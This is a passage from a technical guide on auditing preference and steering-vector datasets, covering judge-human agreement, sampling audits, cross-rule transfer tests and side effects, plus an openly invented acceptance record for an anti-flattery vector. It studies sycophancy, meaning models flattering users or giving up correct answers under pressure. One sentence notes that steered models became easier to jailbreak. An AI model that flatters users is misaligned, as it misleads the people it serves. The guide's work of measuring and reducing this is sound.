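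The most likely reason for the difference is what the flagged pairs contained. Flipping labels corrects the wrong ones, but it also reverses the correct ones and keeps pairs in which neither reply is good. Suppose a filter flags 200 pairs, of which 60 have wrong labels, 50 have correct labels and 90 are useless. Flipping produces 60 good pairs and 50 bad ones, a net gain of only 10, and leaves 90 useless pairs in the dataset as noise. If 150 of the 200 pairs have wrong labels, 20 have correct labels and 30 are useless, the net gain is 130. Removing the flagged pairs has a net gain of zero in both cases, so flipping is worthwhile only if most of them have clearly wrong labels.

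The hand-read sample from HelpSteer2 resembles the first case. Liu and colleagues were closer to the second, because they flipped only pairs for which human labels, guided LLMs or reward models trained on curated data had favoured the rejected reply. HH-RLHF fits the same explanation, because its labels are known to be noisy and it is the only PrefCleanBench dataset on which flipping pairs after a committee vote clearly beat no cleaning.

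The two studies also trained different kinds of models. One trained a reward model, which only has to rank the two replies, so a mediocre reply can serve as the chosen one if the other is worse. Yeh and Li trained a language model, and first had it imitate the chosen replies. On flipped pairs, it therefore imitated replies that the original annotators had rejected. This probably made flipping look worse than it would have with DPO alone, although neither study tested this.

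For steering data, removing or regenerating a failed pair is a safer default than swapping its sides. When opposite system prompts produce the two sides, failed pairs more often have a refusal or a weak contrast than reversed sides, and swapping can't fix a refusal or a weak contrast. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (2025) points out that relabelling can also fail to correct a wrong label or add new errors. A developer should swap the sides only after someone has read the pair and found that each reply clearly belongs on the other side.

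Both studies concern preference data, and their LLM judges date from 2024 and 2025. Liu and colleagues suggest that weak judges may partly explain why LLM-only cleaning added so little. Models have improved a lot since then, so the gap between automatic and human cleaning has probably narrowed, but nobody appears to have repeated either comparison with judges from 2026.

### How well judges and people agree on traits

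In steering data, the usual filter is an LLM judge with a cut-off of 50 out of 100, so what matters is whether people would give the same verdicts. Raw agreement can be misleading here. Suppose two readers check 100 pairs and each calls 90 of them good. They agree on 84 good pairs and 4 bad ones, or 88% in all. But two readers who handed out the same numbers of verdicts at random would agree on 82% (0.9² + 0.1²). Cohen's kappa measures the agreement beyond chance:

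$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. In this example it is 0.06/0.18, or 0.33. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance.

Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026) report the closest human check of a steering filter in *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*. They prompted Qwen2.5 7B to play fictional characters known for a trait, such as cunning, and computed vectors between the two ends of 385 trait scales. GPT-4.1-mini scored each response from 0 at one end of the scale to 100 at the other, and the filter kept responses within about 30 points of the intended end. Four annotators then read 100 responses from ten scales, without knowing the intended trait or GPT-4.1-mini's score.

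Annotators saw the intended trait in 79% of the responses that the filter kept, found 15% ambiguous and saw the opposite trait in 6%. The filter kept 82% of the responses in which people saw the intended trait, but also 37% of those in which they didn't. The annotators agreed with one another on only 76% of responses, and the judge agreed with individual annotators on 73%, so the judge was about as good as one more human reader for these traits.

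If those errors are random, they mainly shorten the difference-of-means vector, in this case to about 73% of its length (79% − 6%, counting ambiguous responses as zero). Preference tuning uses each pair separately. If each side is independently right 79% of the time, both sides are right in only 62% of pairs.

Other studies report higher agreement on easier comparisons. In *Steering at the Source* (2026), three people read 60 pairs of texts and picked the text in each pair that showed more of a trait. They agreed with the judge, GPT-4.1-mini, 92.8% of the time, which corresponds to a kappa of about 0.86. However, every pair matched a text that the judge had scored above 80 with one it had scored between 10 and 30. Moskvoretskii and colleagues chose their comparisons in a similar way, with one score below 20 and the other above 70. Such tests show that a judge can tell extremes apart, but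 not whether it is right about a reply it scores at 55, which would pass a cut-off of 50.

Agreement between human raters and LLM judges also depends on the trait. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) compared 151 human raters with three LLM judges (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro). Both groups rated the open-ended answers of 25 models on five traits. When ratings were averaged for each model, the correlation between humans and judges was 0.63 for guardedness (refusing and being cautious) but only 0.25 for deference. A filter has to judge single answers, so its errors don't average out. On single answers, even the human raters agreed only modestly with one another, with reliabilities from 0.18 to 0.43.

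Averaged over each model, the automatic judges' verbosity ratings had a correlation of 0.87 with word count, compared with 0.44 for the human ratings. People evidently distinguished a long answer from a padded one better than the judges did. A filter that relies on such a judge could therefore select contrastive pairs by length and reintroduce a confound that the developer has just removed.

Using several judges helps only with errors they don't share. Feng and colleagues had models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google score the same steered answers, and the judges' average scores usually differed by less than two points. But Contreras found signs of a shared bias. Models' descriptions of their own responsiveness correlated at 0.53 with the judges' ratings but only 0.18 with people's ratings. This evidence is weak because it covers only 25 models, but comparing judges with each other could not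 have revealed the discrepancy. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) has the same limitation, because it checked a new judge for 53 traits by comparing it with GPT-4.1-mini on three of them.

A fixed cut-off is also less trustworthy than a ranking. *Principal Trait Analysis* (2026) scored traits of people who use AI. Human and LLM scores agreed less closely than two people's scores did, but the human and the LLM usually ranked the cases more similarly than two people did. If the same is true of models' replies, a developer can trust the judge more when it rates one reply as more flattering than its partner than when it gives a reply a specific score, such as 55.

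Most other human checks examine the text a steered model produces. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* reports a kappa of 0.62 between its judge and the majority of three reviewers on 320 comparisons of steered and unsteered outputs. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* reports 0.83 on 600 outputs for labels of whether steering was too weak, successful or too strong. These figures support the evaluation of a vector but don't show whether the pairs used to build it were sound.

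Human checks of the pairs are rare. Perez and colleagues had crowdworkers check the labels of their questions, and Son and colleagues had people review 75 of their prompt sets. For free-text pairs, Wu and Henriksson describe only the judge's cut-off, as is typical. No published study appears to have shown people both sides of free-text steering pairs and asked what differs besides the trait. Asking people to compare two texts is practical. In *Artificial Impressions* (2025), people read two messages and chose the warmer or more competent one, with substantial or almost perfect agreement.

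### Auditing both sides of a filter

Until such studies exist, a developer has to measure the filter on the dataset at hand. That means reading some of the pairs it flagged and some of those it kept. Suppose a filter flags 200 of 1,000 pairs:

| | Flagged | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 200 | 800 |
| Pairs that people read | 50 | 100 |
| Bad pairs among those | 30 | 5 |
| Estimated bad pairs in total | 120 | 40 |

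The filter caught 120 of the dataset's estimated 160 bad pairs, a recall of about 75%. Removing all 200 flagged pairs leaves 800 and lowers the share of bad pairs from 16% to 5%, but it also discards about 80 good pairs. If good pairs are hard to replace, the developer can have people read the flagged pairs and return the good ones to the dataset.

Reading only the flagged pairs would have shown that 60% of them were bad, but not that the filter had missed an estimated 40 others. The kept pairs need a larger sample than the flagged ones because bad pairs are rarer among them and each one found represents more pairs in the full set. With 5 bad pairs in a sample of 100, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6% to 11%, or between 13 and 90 missed pairs. Recall would then be between 57% and 90%, even if the count of 120 bad pairs among those flagged is exact.

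*The Missing Minimal Pair* (2026) describes a dataset of paired sentences about stereotypes, with an audit that covers both the pairs its automatic thresholds accepted and some they rejected. In each of two tasks, volunteers judged 80 accepted pairs, 10 rejected pairs and 10 deliberate mismatches included to check their attention. All 200 judgments took at most an hour. Ten rejected pairs are too few to give a useful estimate of the share of rejected pairs that are good. If 5 of the 10 were good, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 19% to 81%.

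If readers find no defects in a random sample of $n$ pairs, the true defect rate is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence, by the rule of three. For 150 pairs the limit is 2%, because at that rate a sample of 150 would be free of defects only about 5% of the time (0.98¹⁵⁰). A dataset of 1,000 pairs could therefore still contain up to 20 bad ones. Lowering the limit to 1% takes a sample of 300 pairs with no defects.

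The rule assumes that readers recognise every defect they see. If they notice only half, the upper limit on the defect rate for 150 apparently clean pairs rises to 4%. Having two people read the same pairs gives a rough idea of how many defects readers miss, and kappa measures how well the two agree on which pairs are bad. If kappa is low, the guideline needs rewriting before anyone reads more pairs. The developer should also count disagreements separately for the positive and negative sides, because kappa doesn't show whether readers are stricter about one side.

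Developers can also measure a filter's recall by planting errors. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) swaps the two replies in some pairs, so the wrong labels are known. A developer could take 50 pairs that people have approved, swap the replies in some, put a refusal into others, and count how many of these errors the filter catches. Real errors are usually subtler than planted ones, so the result is best read as an upper limit on the filter's recall.

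### Who should check what

Counts by side and classifiers trained on surface features can find small imbalances spread over many pairs, which even careful readers miss. Suppose 12% of flattering replies and 6% of candid ones contain an exclamation mark. Someone who reads 50 pairs sees about six on one side and three on the other, too small a gap to raise suspicion. In 1,000 pairs, the counts are about 120 and 60, a gap of more than four standard errors. Oprea and Bâra report a similar pattern in HH-RLHF. Length, refusal, toxicity and similarity to the prompt each only weakly predicted which reply had won, but adding all four to a reward model's input raised the best AUC from below 0.74 to 0.84.

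Filters are more likely to miss text that is fluent and scores well but is wrong in meaning. For example, a candid reply might say "I can't tell which side you are on" about an essay whose first sentence states its position. The reply has the right tone and length and would score highly for candour, but anyone who checks it against the essay will see that the criticism is false. Without that check, the error goes unnoticed. If many candid replies invent faults, the vector partly represents unfair criticism. An LLM judge can catch some of these cases if its prompt includes the essay and asks whether each criticism is true, but someone first has to realise that this needs checking.

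Once a reader has found a pattern, code can find other instances of it. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) describes an example from legal documents, in which the researchers read only 60 cases, 20 from each of three parts of the data. In one part, 5 of the 20 summaries contained facts that a model had invented because the original forms contained none. Four of those five had the positive label, so the invented text was a clue to the label. Checking the original documents would not have revealed this pattern.

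The researchers then wrote a rule to remove very short documents and forms of that type. It removed 2,639 of 52,841 rows, and 94% of the removed rows had the positive label. Without them, the score of a classifier based on words alone fell from 0.740 to 0.719, while that of one based on richer representations fell only from 0.784 to 0.782, so the invented text had mainly helped the word-based classifier. The reading also showed that about 20% of the labels in another part of the data were wrong, mostly because of confusion over who had won a motion. The team relabelled all 11,177 rows of one part with a more precise scheme and found 1,139 false positives and 164 labels that pointed the wrong way.

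For a steering or preference dataset, the work could be divided like this:

1. People write the definition of the target behaviour and label 50 to 100 pairs, with access to the prompt and any tools they need. These labels become the examples for the judge.
2. Code counts lengths, refusals, duplicates and stock openings on each side, and runs the surface audit.
3. Judges from at least two developers compare the two replies in random order, without knowing which is meant to be positive. They say which shows more of the behaviour, and in a separate prompt they list everything else that differs.
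4. People read the pairs on which the judges disagree, a sample of the flagged pairs and a larger random sample of the kept ones. They answer the same two questions without seeing the judges' answers.
5. The developer turns each pattern that readers find into a count or a judge question, applies it to the whole dataset, and draws a new random sample from what remains.

The last step needs a new sample because the developer wrote the new rules to fit the old sample. If the dataset has only about 100 pairs, people should read all of them after the automatic checks, since sampling would save little time and leave most pairs unread.

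## Testing the learned direction before accepting the dataset

The checks so far detect only flaws that someone has already thought of, such as length gaps, refusals and stock openings, and some flaws don't show in any single pair. As a last step before accepting a dataset, the developer therefore uses it to compute the vector or tune the model, then measures what changes, including behaviour that should have stayed the same.

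### A repair that only changed the answer

In *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, Yuan and Vlachos describe a vector that seemed to work perfectly on a task where a model decides whether a premise entails or contradicts a hypothesis. For example, "Alice is a friend of Bob" entails "Bob is a friend of Alice", while "Alice is married to Bob" contradicts "Alice is married to Alice". Llama 3.2 1B Instruct called almost everything an entailment, getting 99.7% of 11,427 entailments right and none of 4,957 contradictions. In a larger test, 12 of 18 models recognised fewer than 1% of contradictions, although five of those 12 also missed over 90% of entailments, so their problem was not limited to contradictions.

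To fix this, the researchers computed a vector by averaging activations over 100 contradictions that the model got right and subtracting the average over 100 that it got wrong. This description comes from the paper's appendix, and the main text describes the two groups differently. When they added the vector only on contradiction questions, accuracy on those questions reached 100% in all four models they tried.

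Nearly every success ended in the answer "contradiction" and nearly every failure in "entailment". This was a confound, because the answer separated the two groups as reliably as good reasoning would have. The model wrote out its reasoning before answering, so the vector could be tested at each stage separately. Adding it only at the answer gave the full improvement, while adding it only during the reasoning gave none.

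### Cross-rule transfer

Yuan and Vlachos's test, cross-rule transfer, applies the vector where the model needs no help:

1. Run the unsteered model on related kinds of question that have the same possible answers. Keep the kinds on which it is at least 95% accurate.
2. Add the vector to all of these questions.
3. Measure accuracy again, count the errors that consist of the answer the vector was meant to promote, and test whether the change exceeds chance.
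4. If accuracy is still at least 95%, count the vector as a genuine repair. If accuracy has dropped significantly and most errors are the promoted answer, the vector only biases the model towards that answer.

With the steering vector applied, Llama's accuracy on 500 entailment questions fell from 99.6% to 40.4%. The model wrongly answered "contradiction" 298 times, compared with twice without the vector. A general-knowledge test would not have revealed this, because its questions never call for the answer "contradiction".

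Several controls point the same way:

| Control | Result |
|---|---|
| Add a constant to the raw score of the answer "contradiction" | Same accuracy as the vector on three other reasoning tests |
| Assign the success and failure labels at random | The vector still turns every "entailment" into "contradiction" |
| Use the first principal component instead of the mean difference | Accuracy on entailment questions falls to 44.2% |
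| Build a vector from failures on MNLI, a set of more natural sentences | Accuracy on questions the model had handled well falls to 35.4% |
| Map Llama's vector into Qwen 3.5 9B's activations | Accuracy rises from 6.2% to 96.6% |

The first control is not fully independent, because the researchers chose the constant to match the vector's effect on the scores. It still shows that accuracy can be misleading. On one of the three tests, Llama scored 50% both before and after steering, even though all its answers had changed from "entailment" to "contradiction".

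The result for shuffled labels is odd, because shuffling should cancel most of the difference between the groups. The researchers rescaled every vector to the same length, which may explain the result, since rescaling would have amplified even a small leftover difference along the answer direction to full strength. That difference would then point towards or away from "contradiction" by chance, so a developer who uses this control should repeat it with many shuffles.

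The results at different steering strengths seem to conflict with the paper's claim that no strength repairs contradictions without damaging entailments. In the paper's table, accuracy on the original benchmark is 100% at strengths of 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0, and collapses only at 1.5, the strength used in the transfer test. The unsteered accuracy in that table, 69.6%, covers both kinds of question, so weaker steering apparently fixed one kind without damaging the other.

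Even that wouldn't prove better reasoning. Suppose "entailment" outscores "contradiction" by 4 points on true entailments and by 1 point on true contradictions. Adding 2 points to "contradiction" then makes every answer correct, while adding 5 makes every answer "contradiction". The model's scores already separated the two kinds of example, and the added points only moved the threshold between them. A developer should therefore run the transfer test at several strengths, including the one intended for use.

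The evidence from Qwen 3.5 9B is weaker because the model scored only 45.2% on the entailment questions, far below the 95% needed to qualify for the test. Its vector pointed towards "entailment", so accuracy rose to 74.2%, which could be mistaken for a fix. The same vector cut accuracy on ProntoQA, one of the three other tests, from 78% to 22%.

The paper reports no results for its three remedies, described earlier. Balancing the answer classes in the success and failure groups would be hard for Llama, which had no successes on contradictions and only about 31 failures on entailments. If the vector contained only the label directions, projecting them out may leave little but noise. Swapping the labels in the question templates fixes the data itself and is the remedy most similar to balancing answer letters. After trying any of the three, a developer has to repeat the transfer test on the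 new vector.

### Candour on essays that deserve praise

The matching test for a vector meant to reduce flattery uses strong essays. If the unsteered model praises them accurately, the steered model should too.

In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, Buchan (2026) ran a similar test on Llama 3 8B Instruct. The steering vector was the average activation before disagreeing replies minus the average before agreeing ones. Buchan tested both sides of every topic, such as "The Earth is flat" and "The Earth is round". On topics where the model had agreed with whichever side the user took, steering cut agreement by 89%. It also cut agreement with true statements by 14%, from a similar starting level. The model had accepted under 6% of the clearly false statements even without steering, so a test on those alone would have missed the drop in agreement with true ones.

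The damage also depended on the prompt. At half that strength, agreement with true statements fell by 3% when the prompt set up a chat between friends, but from 100% to 70% when the prompt was neutral. These results come mainly from one model, because the method barely worked on a second, but they are still a good reason to test a vector under more than one kind of prompt.

The judge in such a test needs a precise definition of flattery. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) separates agreement (adopting the user's position) from praise (how favourably a reply rates the user or the user's work). It found that most excessive praise concerned the work, as in the essay data. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) also treats the two as separate behaviours, but its measure of praise doesn't distinguish deserved praise from undeserved. A judge of essay feedback has to make that distinction, so it needs the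 essay and an independent rating of its quality.

The test should also use free text. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) uses multiple-choice scores only as a sanity check, because they measure only the choice of an answer token. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) used multiple-choice results to choose the layer for their sycophancy vectors, then tried the vectors on 20 open-ended prompts. The sycophancy score assigned by a judge rose from 23.0 to 49.5 out of 100 in SmolLM3 3B, but only from 27.2 to 28.0 in OLMo 3 7B.

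### Effects on other behaviours

Few vectors change only one behaviour. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, steering one behaviour significantly changed between 22 and 33 others on average, depending on the model. The typical significant change was 0.20 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale, whereas random directions changed scores by about 0.007. A rule that allowed no side effects would reject almost every vector, so the rule needs to limit how large they can be.

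The study used two screening rules. A vector counted as valid if it moved the score for its target behaviour significantly in the intended direction on at least one of six prompt sets, and never significantly in the wrong direction. Between 47 and 52 of the 67 behaviours passed, depending on the model. The study used a stricter rule to choose its prompt sets. In a trial run, steering had to move a blinded judge's score for the target behaviour by at least 1.5 times the largest effect on any other behaviour.

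The study applied the 1.5 ratio only to prompt sets, but a developer can also use it to test a vector. Suppose a flattery vector raises flattery by 0.9 points. If its next largest effect is a 0.4-point rise in warmth, the ratio is 2.25 and the vector passes. If it also raises terseness by 0.8 points, the ratio falls to about 1.1 and the vector fails. This test could also reveal the side effects of Anderson and colleagues' mixed datasets, which a test of the target trait alone would miss.

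The ratio covers only the behaviours on the list, so a short list makes the test easier to pass. It misses any behaviour that the test prompts don't elicit, and it allows many small side effects as long as none is large. It also depends on the judge's scores. When one of the study's researchers rated replies for 15 behaviours without seeing those scores, the researcher's and judge's rankings reached the planned correlation of 0.70 for only four behaviours.

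Comparing vectors can't replace testing them by steering the model. Among pairs of behaviours that significantly affected each other, 18–26% had opposite effects, with one behaviour increasing the other but being reduced by it. In Gemma 3 4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. The cosine between two vectors is the same whichever one is used for steering, so it can't predict this difference. A vector's cosine with the refusal direction also didn't predict its effect on refusals.

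Xu and Sun (2026), in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, compared each vector with one built in the same way for a rival target. They made vectors for Kantian ethics, in which the rightness of an act depends on the rule it follows, and utilitarianism, in which it depends on the welfare the act produces. A judge scored every reply on both frameworks. If the Kantian vector raises the Kantian score by 0.10 and the utilitarian vector raises that same score by 0.09, only 0.01 of the gain is specific to the Kantian vector.

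In all three models, this specific effect was smaller than 1/12 of the scale, the minimum the researchers had set for a useful gain. At the higher strength, between a twentieth and a third of the vector pairs produced identical replies. Written instructions, by contrast, separated the two frameworks clearly. Both vectors came from a contrast with a neutral instruction, so both mostly represented a request to apply some ethical framework. Only 5–8% of their squared length distinguished them. Vectors built the same way for an optimistic and a pessimistic tone did have distinct effects. For the essay data, a developer could build a warmth vector from the same prompts and check that the flattery vector changes undeserved praise more than the warmth vector does.

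A plain instruction is also a useful benchmark for side effects. Yang and colleagues compared 23 ways of controlling a model and found that any activation-steering method with a stronger effect than their main prompting method also had larger side effects overall.

In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé (2026) add a test under changed conditions. They steered models to stop refusing harmless requests. The models still refused plainly harmful ones but became easier to jailbreak. For essay feedback, a comparable test might have the user insist that a teacher has already called the essay perfect.

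### Before and after preference tuning

A preference-tuned model has no multiplier to set to zero, so the developer compares it with the model from just before tuning on the target behaviour, output length, refusal rate and repetition. Both versions should answer the same prompts with the same sampling settings. The token limit should be high enough not to cut off long answers, and the refusal test should include both harmless and harmful requests.

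Counting the prompts whose verdicts change makes small shifts easier to see. Suppose 14 of 500 harmless prompts get a different verdict after tuning, with 12 newly refused and 2 newly answered. The refusal rate rises by only 2 points, but if changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 1% of the time.

The result also depends on which checkpoints are compared. Yang, Zehr and colleagues measured sycophancy after each training stage in three openly documented models. In OLMo 3, agreement with users' opinions rose from 79.6% before DPO to 93.5% in the final model. DPO accounted for 2.2 of those 13.9 points, and a later reinforcement-learning stage added the rest. Testing also requires more than one measure of sycophancy. In Tülu 3, DPO raised agreement with opinions from 84.8% to 92.0%, but the rate at which the model gave up correct answers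 under pressure fell from 50.9% to 45.1%.

The same study shows why measuring the gap between chosen and rejected replies can't replace testing the model. The chosen replies scored higher along the sycophancy direction in all three model families, but preference tuning raised measured sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons.

If output length has grown, a second training run can help show whether the pairs caused it. The developer matches the lengths within each pair, keeps the number of pairs and the training settings the same, and trains again. If answers grew from 300 to 390 tokens with the original data but only to 312 with the matched data, the length gap probably accounts for about 78 of the 90 extra tokens. If most of the gain in candour also disappears, either the original model seemed more candid mostly because its answers were longer, or the matching removed candid content along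 with the extra words. Repeating the original run with another random seed shows how much the results vary when the data stays the same. This is practical advice, not an established protocol, though the earlier experiment on section headings also compared unbalanced pairs with balanced ones.

### An acceptance record for the essay-feedback data

The following record is invented. A developer wants to subtract a flattery vector so that a model gives more candid feedback. The dataset began with 500 prompts, half with weak essays and half with strong ones, and 320 pairs remain after filtering. The developer set all the limits before testing, then tried the vector on 100 new weak essays and 100 new strong ones.

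| Check | Result | Limit | Basis of the limit | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals left in the pairs | 0 | 0 | Convention | Pass |
| Pairs with a longer flattering reply | 52% | 45–55% | Chance range for 320 pairs | Pass |
| Surface classifier, AUC | 0.53 | At most 0.55 | Chance range from swapped labels | Pass |
| Defects in 150 pairs read by people | 0 | 0 | Convention | Pass |
| Judge's ranking against people's, 40 replies to weak essays | 0.81 | At least 0.70 | *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* | Pass |
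| Flattery of weak essays, 0 to 1 | 0.48 to 0.21 | Fall of at least 0.08 | Xu and Sun | Pass |
| Extra fall compared with random vectors | 0.25 | At least 0.04 | Xu and Sun | Pass |
| Own effect divided by largest other effect | 0.27/0.12 = 2.3 | At least 1.5 | *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, for prompt sets | Pass |
| Loss of coherence, 0 to 1 | 0.02 | At most 0.05 | Xu and Sun | Pass |
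| Rise in perplexity (how improbable the unsteered model finds the text) | 9% | At most 20% | *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* | Pass |
| Rise in refusals | 0.5 points | At most 2 points | Xu and Sun | Pass |
| Change in reply length | 6% shorter | At most 10% | Convention | Pass |
| Strong essays that get the praise they deserve | 97% to 58% | At least 95% | Yuan and Vlachos | **Fail** |

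The developer first reads the 39 replies that lost their praise. Most of them dwell on a trivial fault, such as a missing comma, and never mention that the essay is good. The developer then looks for the same pattern in the pairs, checking weak and strong essays separately. The filter had removed 10 of the 250 pairs about weak essays but 170 of the 250 about strong ones. In 65 of the 80 remaining pairs about strong essays, the candid reply contains no praise.

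The cause is the filter's judge, which rated any warm praise as flattery. When a candid reply praised a strong essay, its flattery score exceeded the cut-off for candid replies, and the filter discarded the pair. The remaining pairs mostly contrasted praise with criticism. The earlier checks couldn't catch this because each surviving reply was fair when read alone, the comparison of the judge's ratings with people's ratings covered only weak essays, and the list of other behaviours didn't include deserved praise.

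The developer changes the judge's question to "Does this reply praise the essay more than it deserves?" and gives the judge each essay's quality rating. This restores 150 of the discarded pairs, bringing the total to 470. The developer also rewrites the 65 candid replies to include the praise the essays deserve. With the new vector, 96 of the 100 strong essays get the praise they deserve. To check that the improvement doesn't come from the larger number of pairs, the developer builds another set of 470 by adding 150 new pairs about weak essays to the original 320. With the vector from that set, only 59 of the strong essays get the praise they deserve.

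The repaired vector lowers flattery of weak essays to 0.25 instead of 0.21, so some of the original effect evidently came from suppressing praise in general. All the other checks have to be run again, since the new and rewritten replies could have brought back a length gap.

A limit taken from a study may be no better founded than a convention. Yuan and Vlachos chose 95% for logic questions, and the 1/12 in Xu and Sun's rule is half a point on their six-point scoring scheme. Neither number is a level at which harm is known to begin. Sample size matters too, since 96 successes out of 100 are compatible with a true rate of about 90%. The developer therefore tests 300 more strong essays. The model gives 288 of them the praise they deserve, and the developer accepts the dataset for this model, layer and steering strength.
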